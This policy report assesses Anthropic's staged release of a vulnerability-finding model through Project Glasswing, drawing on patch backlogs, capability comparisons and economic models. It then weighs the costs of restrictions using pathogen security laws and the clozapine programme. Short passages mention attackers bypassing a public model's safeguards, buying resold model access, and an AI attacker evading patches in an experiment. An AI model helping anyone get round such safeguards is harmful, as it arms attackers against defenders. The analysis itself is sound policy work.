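Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, is the largest test of the argument so far. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the launch. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

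Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired in total. Software companies usually keep a flaw secret until they have a patch or about 90 days have passed, so outsiders could not count the repairs themselves.

The record is clearer for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned separately. At the April launch, Anthropic said more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. It later published a running count. Openwall (2026), which runs a security mailing list, reproduced the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

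| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects notified | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to them | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Although the share of flaws with a patch doubled, the backlog tripled. Maintainers had patched a only slightly larger share of the serious flaws, 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. These numbers somewhat understate the repairs, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some reports may be false alarms that need no repair. But they are far below the rates in the toy example. Over those five months, Anthropic reported roughly 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23.

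### Why checking and patching fell behind

After a model finds a possible flaw, someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. A maintainer then has to design a patch that fixes the flaw without breaking anything else, and users have to install it. Mythos Preview made finding flaws much faster, but people still had to do most of this work.

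Anthropic hired six outside security firms to check its findings. By November, its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed about 94% of those. Only 1,862 reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 without the outside check, some at the maintainers' request.

Maintainers became the next bottleneck. Many are volunteers, and the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes them as already under unprecedented stress, partly from floods of AI-generated bug reports. According to Anthropic, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

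Businesses that repaired their own code fixed flaws much faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, although it then ran on the weaker Opus 4.7. They could assign paid staff and did not have to persuade a stranger to accept the change. In a separate open-source programme, the security firm Trail of Bits sent proposed fixes with its reports. Maintainers had adopted fixes for 466 of the 2,036 potential flaws it reported (about 23%), compared with 12% for Anthropic's reports. Supplying a fix probably helps, although Trail of Bits' 70 projects may also have been easier to work with than Anthropic's 680.

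AI can write patches too, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview for this. But a patch that stops one attack may not stop the next. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI defenders changed a program's code and an AI attacker tried to break in again. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds. In one of those rounds, a test confirmed that the patch had stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the patch and found a way around it. The same agents continued from one round to the next, so the rounds were not independent trials, and the result does not mean that 98% of AI-written patches fail.

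Finding flaws faster cannot make up for patching them slowly. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attackers and defenders mathematically and finds that the slower of discovery and patching determines whether defenders can keep the total number of attacks within bounds. Doubling both sides' abilities can even make things worse. In one example, attackers' activity grows at a rate of 0.15, while defenders find flaws at 0.25 and patch them at 0.20, and the expected total is 34 exploits. After the doubling, attackers' activity grows at 0.55, while defenders find flaws at 0.50 and patch them at 1.20. Discovery is now slower than the growth in attacks, so the expected total has no limit despite the faster patching.

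Anthropic drew a similar lesson. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting, repairing and distributing fixes.

### How much of the improvement came from Mythos?

A head start is worth little if the restricted tool is no better than the tools attackers already have. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on this question, distinguishing between finding a flaw and developing an exploit for it.

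Mythos Preview was clearly better at developing exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead.

Epoch was less sure about finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic's free credits also let the partners search more, which may explain part of the increase. An earlier model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

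The clearest example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Reviewers had already checked its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than the earlier tools. But curl is one of the most carefully checked programs in the world, so a poor result there is weak evidence about neglected software.

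The security company AISLE went further and claimed that small open-weight models could detect flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. The R Street Institute, a think tank, reports that all eight models AISLE tested detected the best-known of these flaws, in the FreeBSD operating system. However, AISLE had given the models the relevant code, and recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code is much easier than searching millions of lines for it.

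Epoch thought Mythos's practical advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgements of severity. These are less impressive than discovering flaws no other model could find, but they save human reviewers' time, which is what defenders lack most.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) used several more months of data to compare 13 Glasswing members with 267 Chinese firms, which could not use Anthropic's models. Relative to the Chinese firms, published flaws more than doubled in the Glasswing group, an increase of about 36 per member each month. High-impact flaws increased about two and a half times. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the estimated increase was only about 40% and much less certain. Neither comparison separates the effect of the model from that of spending more on the search.

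Mosk also found that the Glasswing group repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. This is consistent with the open-source backlog, because his sample is mainly rich companies with their own security staff and his figures include only disclosed flaws. He found about 470 extra disclosures a month, which is small compared with the 10,000 serious flaws that partners found in the first weeks. Many of those 10,000 may still have been waiting for repairs.

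### Gans's model of a bank and an attacker

A developer that can choose how long to exclude attackers needs a way to decide when the delay is no longer worthwhile. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2026), models this choice with one bank and one attacker. Both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs to find only one to break in. A policymaker chooses how long the bank has the AI model to itself and how much of the harm from a breach the bank must pay for.

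Making the bank liable gives it a reason to use its head start, because a bank that pays nothing for a breach may not bother to search for flaws. But stronger liability also makes the attacker hurry to find a flaw before the bank repairs it. In the toy example, where the bank repairs 10% of flaws a week, an attacker who waits seven weeks has less than half as many to find. The rush cancels some of the benefit of the repairs, and the bank's extra spending may then exceed the harm it prevents. Gans therefore finds that it can be best to make the bank pay for only part of the harm.

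A longer head start reduces this problem because the attacker cannot rush to use a model it does not have. Gans therefore finds that liability should stay the same or rise as the head start gets longer, and that full liability is best if the head start is long enough. But a longer head start also makes everyone else wait for a useful tool. If they lose a lot by waiting, a shorter head start with partial liability may be better.

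Depending on the circumstances, the best policy in the model can be to withhold the AI model, stage access to it or release it immediately. The trade-off can be put roughly like this:

| Policy | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Withholding | Wider access would do more harm than good even after the bank has had time to make repairs |
| Staged access | The repairs made during the delay prevent more harm than the delay causes |
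| Immediate release | Wider access is so valuable that even a short delay costs more than it saves |

Gans also finds that if AI makes both sides better at searching, staged access becomes the best choice in more situations, but the head start doesn't have to be longer. One likely reason is that a bank with a better tool also finishes sooner.

The policy results apply when the bank's software starts with few flaws. That may be true of a well-run bank, but Glasswing reported thousands of flaws in open-source projects. The bank in the model also repairs its own software. In practice, much of the delay comes from volunteers who owe nobody compensation and from users who have not installed a patch.

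*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) includes some of these delays. In the paper's model, the defender has to detect a flaw, build, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it, while the attacker only has to detect the flaw and build an exploit. Giving both sides a better AI model at once still leaves the attacker with fewer steps, and withholding it from both leaves their positions unchanged. Giving it to the defender first works best because the defender benefits from the gap between the two sides' tools, not from how good the tools are.

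The model also includes the danger that a patch will reveal the flaw it fixes, which the toy example leaves out. Once a company ships a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed, then build an exploit for users who have not updated. Even if defenders find a flaw first, attackers may therefore exploit it before users install the patch.

The conclusion depends on the attacker staying one generation behind throughout the head start. That is a strong assumption, since outsiders reportedly used Mythos Preview from the day Anthropic announced it. Landolt and colleagues also took their estimates of AI capabilities from a panel of language models. They found that early access for defenders remained best across a wide range of these estimates, but this is reassuring only if the true values lie within that range.

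### How quickly others caught up

On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027). Epoch's estimate suggests a similar timeline. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend in April, an ordinary frontier model would reach its level of exploit development in about November.

Other American developers were already fairly close. On ExploitBench, a test of developing working exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, according to figures that Mosk collected. In a larger test with 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview exploited 157 and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. The delays that the US government requested added only days or weeks to the head start.

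Anthropic also shortened the head start by releasing Fable 5 to the public nine weeks after launching Glasswing. The head start then depended on Fable's safeguards as well as on who could use Mythos, because anyone who bypassed those safeguards would have much the same tool as the defenders.

Open-weight models were further behind. The best Chinese one in Mosk's comparison, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 21.4 on ExploitBench in the summer of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If ordinary frontier models reached Mythos Preview's level in November 2026 and open-weight models followed four to seven months later, anyone could download a model that capable between about March and June 2027. After that, no developer could restore the head start by changing its rules.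 These dates are a rough extrapolation, and Epoch's confidence interval alone could move them by several months either way.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, could make this happen sooner. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither article shows that anyone copied Mythos's hacking skills. Staged access makes copying harder at first because few people can collect the model's answers, but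 this protection weakens as more customers get access.

The Chinese security company Qihoo 360 has claimed to have a tool equivalent to Mythos. If that is true, the head start over at least one Chinese company had already ended. But Qihoo 360 sells security products and benefits from the comparison, and the British and American test results above are for other companies' models. If many Chinese firms had such a tool, one might also expect them to have published a surge of flaws like the one at Glasswing's partners, and they did not. This is weak evidence against the claim, because Chinese law requires companies to report flaws to the government within two days and restricts what they can share abroad, so a tool could find many flaws that never appear in public records.

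Defenders and attackers may also find the same flaws using different tools. The security company VulnCheck noticed that maintainers had patched several of the flaws Anthropic found before Anthropic reported them. In one case, AISLE had already found the flaw and supplied a fix. If two defenders can find a flaw independently, an attacker may find it too, even without access to the restricted model.

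### Did the head start fail?

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

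This is evidence that the spread of AI has helped attackers, but not that Glasswing failed. Glasswing was meant to remove unknown flaws before attackers could find them. Attacks that ordinary precautions would stop mostly exploit other weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and outdated software. Restricting Mythos could not prevent these attacks, because cheaper models were good enough. Resold access is more worrying because it means some attackers are getting around the rules on who may use a model, though the centre's findings do not suggest that they obtained Mythos.

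Better evidence of failure would be a rise in attacks on previously unknown flaws in the software that Glasswing's partners had searched. Mosk found no such rise. The share of the partners' published flaws that attackers exploited fell, mainly because the partners published many more flaws that nobody was exploiting. The number exploited did not change significantly, but he could rule out only a doubling, not a moderate increase or decrease. There is therefore also no proof yet that the head start prevented any attacks. His count covers flaws published up to May, each followed for up to three months, so it ends before the rise that the British centre reported.

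Many of the exploits that attackers used in 2026 may also predate Glasswing, as Mosk points out. If the partners did remove flaws that attackers would otherwise have found later, the benefit would appear only gradually.

Large companies appear to be still using the time. Schneier notes that Microsoft patched a record 570 flaws in one month and about 620 in the next, and considers this a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. Smaller organisations are in a weaker position. Three security bodies warned in a joint report, cited in CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*, that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. If Microsoft finishes a patch three months before attackers can exploit the flaw, a hospital that takes six months to install it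 is still exposed for three months.

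## What do restrictions cost legitimate users?

Giving some users access to a capability first delays access for everyone else. Institutions that restrict a dangerous capability usually explain the harm they hope to prevent, but seldom measure what legitimate users lose. Researchers have studied that loss for two American restrictions, the security laws on dangerous pathogens and a programme that controlled the supply of clozapine, a schizophrenia drug. The government ended the clozapine programme in 2025, so that case also shows what it takes to remove a restriction.

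### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened the law on select agents, which laboratories can now handle only with registration, background checks and detailed records. In 2010 Dias and colleagues, a team led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University, published a study comparing research on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus before and after 2002. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent, as a control. If research had become more expensive for reasons unrelated to the laws, *Klebsiella* research should have become more expensive too.

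Their measure was the number of research papers per million dollars of US funding. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) gives the results, and dividing a million dollars by each one gives the cost of a paper:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Cost per paper before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
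| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

One team concluded that the cost of select agent research had risen roughly two- to fivefold. The cost per paper also rose by about half for *Klebsiella*, which the select agent laws did not cover. After allowing for that rise, anthrax papers became about 3.7 times as expensive, and Ebola papers only about 1.5 times.

Even these lower figures may exaggerate the effect of the laws. The team acknowledged that it could not match grants to particular papers. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, adds that the study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for. Experiments on infected animals in high-containment laboratories are very expensive, so a shift towards them would raise the cost per paper whatever the rules. Morse also notes that universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants,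 though this should have affected *Klebsiella* research too. Morse worked at CDC and had helped design the original rules, so he is not neutral, but his objections are reasonable. Funding for select agents also surged after the attacks, and a field that suddenly receives a lot of money may spend much of it on buildings and new staff before any papers appear.

By other measures, the field grew. More scientists joined it, they published more papers each year, and the work spread to more institutions, although authors also left sooner than before. The laws therefore did not stifle the research, at least while funding was rising. The likely loss is the additional research that the extra money could have funded. If anthrax research had lost efficiency only as fast as *Klebsiella* research did, a million dollars would have produced about 11 papers after 2002 instead of 3.

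Interviews suggest that some of the money and time went to security and waiting. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Casman reports that laboratories spent research money on cameras, guards and walls, and that some scientists said their work took twice as long. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, recalled that in 1998 she got clearance for the highest-containment laboratory in about a month. By 2010, new staff were waiting six to nine months to enter the level below. She had also spent nine months trying to obtain a sample of the virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan.

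In one survey, about 40% of respondents said they had used research funds for required security upgrades. But in a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators said the government should regulate these agents.

The largest burdens on legitimate users may be ones that nobody has measured. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, interviewed people in universities, public health laboratories and industry. They heard of institutions that admitted fewer visiting scientists or gave up select agent work, and of researchers who switched to unregulated organisms. But they found little or no quantitative data on these effects and interviewed too few people to estimate how common each one was.

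### What the clozapine programme required

Clozapine is the only drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved for schizophrenia that has not responded to other treatments. It can also reduce suicidal behaviour. But in some patients it causes severe neutropenia, a shortage of white blood cells called neutrophils, which leaves the body unable to fight infections. *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 1975, within six months of the drug's introduction in Finland, 17 patients developed the most extreme form and eight died. Several countries withdrew the drug.

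The FDA approved clozapine in 1989 on condition that manufacturers restrict its distribution. Regular blood tests can reveal a falling neutrophil count early enough to stop the drug, so the manufacturers kept registries of patients' results. In 2015 the FDA merged the registries into one programme, a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy. The table compares that programme with the arrangements since June 2025.

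| | Under the programme | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Prescriber** | Get certified, enrol each patient, report neutrophil counts | Test patients as the label recommends and warn them of the risk |
| **Pharmacy** | Get certified, check enrolment and blood results before dispensing | No special checks |
| **Patient** | Enrol and have regular blood tests | Tests still recommended, but no enrolment |

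The tests were weekly for six months and fortnightly for the next six, about 39 in the first year, and monthly after that. Some European countries require weekly tests for a shorter period.

### Delayed and missed treatment

The programme required paperwork from several people before a patient could get the drug. If a doctor had not reported a result, the pharmacy could not confirm that the drug was safe to dispense, even if the patient's blood was normal. A missed delivery matters more for clozapine than for most drugs, because these patients have already tried the alternatives without success. Psychiatric News (2025) reported that interruptions were sometimes life-threatening. At an FDA meeting in November 2024, patients, carers and clinicians described relapses, hospital admissions and some suicide attempts after delays, according to *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia* (2025).

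Testimony can establish that such cases occurred, but not how many. Prescribing figures are more systematic but harder to interpret. Preusch and colleagues estimate that 20–30% of people with schizophrenia might benefit from clozapine, while fewer than 10% generally get it in the United States. Adjusted for population, clozapine prescriptions under Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for older people, fell by 18% between 2015 and 2020. But prescribing varied up to ninefold between states subject to the same programme, so local habits and services must matter a great deal.

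In a national survey, *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing* (Sarpatwari and colleagues, 2025), two-thirds of responding clozapine prescribers agreed that the programme's advantages outweighed its disadvantages. They valued the clear instructions on testing and the conversations with patients that the tests prompted, which is useful evidence that the programme was more than bureaucracy. But the survey covered only doctors who prescribed clozapine, so it left out any who had avoided the drug because of the paperwork, and their patients would have lost the most.

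### Why the FDA ended the programme

The FDA had already seen how disruptive the programme could be. The agency relaxed enforcement four days after a revised version started in November 2021, according to a timeline from the manufacturers' group, CPMG (2024). It then reviewed the whole programme.

The agency examined whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether clinicians now understood it better, and to what extent they tested their patients. It used 20 years of data from several health systems, including the one for military veterans. According to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, 13 published studies found that about 1% of users developed severe neutropenia, and up to 6% of those who developed it died. That is at most about six deaths per 10,000 users. Most of these patients were under some form of monitoring, so the figure does not show how dangerous clozapine would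 be without blood tests.

It didn't need to show that, because the FDA was not proposing to abandon the tests. The FDA was judging whether doctors would keep testing if nobody made them report the results. The programme's benefit was only the extra tests that resulted from enforcement and the extra lives those tests saved.

The FDA's outside advisers voted 14–1 both that the reporting and checking requirements were unnecessary and against compulsory education for prescribers and pharmacists. One of them, the epidemiologist Sascha Dublin, wanted to support monitoring without a "punitive and technocratic approach" (Psychiatric News, 2024). In February 2025 the FDA announced that it no longer expected anyone to take part in the programme, and it removed the programme on 13 June. The FDA (2025) explained that clinicians now understood the risk better than in 1989, and that the drug's label, with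 a prominent warning and a new guide for patients, was enough to control it. The agency expected the removal to improve access.

### Prescribing since 2025

So far the improvement looks modest. Preusch and colleagues examined the health records of about 200,000 American adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder, from January 2024 to May 2026. The rate of new clozapine prescriptions did not jump when the FDA announced the change, but it then rose gradually. It averaged 9.9 per 10,000 patients a month before the change and 15.0 afterwards. The share of patients with a current prescription rose from about 6% to 7%.

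The number of new prescriptions fell from 154 a month to 140, but the rate rose because the number of patients in the database who could start clozapine fell by about a third. If the missing patients came mainly from clinics that seldom prescribed clozapine, the rate could have risen even if no doctor changed how they prescribed. The study also had no comparison group and did not cover state psychiatric hospitals, where many patients start the drug. It is therefore weak evidence that ending the programme helped. It did not measure infections or deaths, so it cannot show whether patients became less safe.

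Other barriers remain. The FDA still recommends the same blood tests, which probably take up more of a patient's time than enrolment did. *Discontinuation of the Clozapine Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (2025) reports that a large study found no added risk when patients went from monthly to three-monthly tests after the first year, so the tests may be more frequent than necessary. Rubio (2026), in *Clozapine Remains Underused After REMS Elimination*, blames the drug's underuse on payment rules that don't account for the extra care clozapine patients need. In one survey of 155 psychiatric nurses who can prescribe, only about a fifth said they were likely to prescribe clozapine now that the programme had ended. This suggests that users may not return at once when an institution removes a restriction after decades.

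### A break-even rule

A restriction is worthwhile when the harm it prevents exceeds the benefits it blocks plus the cost of running it. In symbols, the condition is *nrH* > *B* + *C*, where *n* is the number of harmful events expected each year without the restriction, *r* is the share of them it prevents, *H* is the harm from each, *B* is the yearly value of the benefits it blocks, and *C* is its yearly running cost.

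Suppose a group of laboratories has 20 accidents a year, each causing $1 million in damage. A new procedure would prevent half of them, saving $10 million a year. It would also delay or stop research worth $4 million and cost $3 million to run, leaving a net gain of $3 million. It would break even if it prevented 35% of the accidents.

Now suppose that the same procedure, at the same cost, again halves the risk, this time of a single disaster that would do $100 billion of damage.

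| Yearly chance of disaster without the procedure | Expected harm prevented per year | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 million | Gain of $43 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 million | Loss of $2 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.5 million | Loss of $6.5 million |

The procedure breaks even when the yearly chance of the disaster is about 1 in 7,000, so it is worthwhile if the chance is 1 in 1,000 but not if it is 1 in 10,000. Experience would hardly help the laboratories distinguish these two risks, because a century without the disaster has about a 90% chance of happening at the higher risk and a 99% chance at the lower one. They could check the procedure's effect on ordinary accidents more easily, because a fall from 20 accidents to 10 would probably be noticeable within a year or two.

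People may reasonably want to accept larger losses than the rule allows to avoid an irreparable catastrophe. The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are, which matters when small firms or foreign users lose access to an AI model while its developer's favoured customers keep it.

Restrictions on pathogens can also affect how much harm an epidemic causes. The National Academies warn that select agent rules may impede research that would protect people against the same organisms. If a rule halves the chance of an epidemic but the loss of vaccine research doubles the damage, the expected harm is unchanged, and the burden of operating under the rule brings no benefit.

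### Why prevented harm is hard to measure

The benefits of a successful restriction are hard to observe because they are harms that never happen. According to Morse, American institutions filed 727 reports of lost or released select agents between 2004 and 2010, and none of theft. The rules may have deterred thieves, or there may have been hardly anyone who wanted to steal a pathogen.

Even a clear success for the rules would leave little evidence. In 1995, before they existed, Larry Wayne Harris, a man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, used a faked letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria by post. No law prohibited him from having them. Staff at the supplier became suspicious only when he phoned to ask why the vials had not arrived, and the authorities found them unopened in his car. Today the supplier would have to refuse an unregistered buyer.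 The only record would be a rejected order, and nobody would know whether the refusal had prevented an attack.

Accident risks are not much better understood. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) describe their firm's assessment of gain-of-function research for the US government. They lacked the data to estimate the absolute risk of a laboratory accident, which the break-even rule requires, and could say only that some experiments were riskier than others.

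The burdens on legitimate users are easier to see than the harms that restrictions prevent, but they are easy to dismiss because they are spread thinly over many people. If paperwork delays treatment by two days for each of 10,000 patients, they lose about 55 years of treatment in total, though no single delay would seem to justify an inquiry. The most serious harms to users may be as hard to see as the harms prevented. A doctor may well suspect clozapine if a patient taking it dies of an infection, but nobody is likely to blame the drug's registry when a patient dies by suicide because a doctor never offered it. Similarly, AI developers can count the harmless requests their classifiers block but not the projects that users never attempt.

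### Why the clozapine rules could end

The FDA could study clozapine because its harm, severe neutropenia, was uncommon but not extremely rare. At a rate of 1%, records of 30,000 users should contain about 300 cases, enough to show when the risk is highest and whether doctors are testing for it. Researchers also did not have to wait for deaths, because blood counts show the danger earlier.

The agency could also act on its findings without waiting for a new law, since it had required the programme and could tell the manufacturers to stop it. The advisers' public vote made the decision easier to defend if a patient later died.

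Finally, the FDA had a substitute safeguard in the warnings and recommended tests, which protect patients without making each delivery depend on a form. These are weaker than a pharmacy check if a doctor is careless, but the agency had evidence that most doctors knew what to do. Even with these advantages, the United States restricted clozapine's distribution for more than 35 years.

The select agent rules are harder to relax. *Trimming tiers* (2025) notes that the government has no mechanism for evaluating whether they reduce risk, and no public criteria for removing an organism from the list. The article calls this a "regulatory one-way street", a slight exaggeration, because a review ordered in 2010 cut the list from 79 agents to 66. But officials have changed Tier 1, the most restricted group, only twice since creating it, both times by adding to it. The rules also discourage research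 that might justify removing an organism, such as work on a vaccine.

*Trimming tiers* proposes setting thresholds in advance, such as an effective vaccine or treatment, that would prompt officials to reconsider an organism's status. The government would give priority to the experiments needed to meet those thresholds. The US endangered species list already works somewhat like this, with published criteria for adding and removing species. Officials still wouldn't know how many attacks the rules had prevented, but researchers can measure how well a vaccine works, and an effective one would reduce the harm from an attack.
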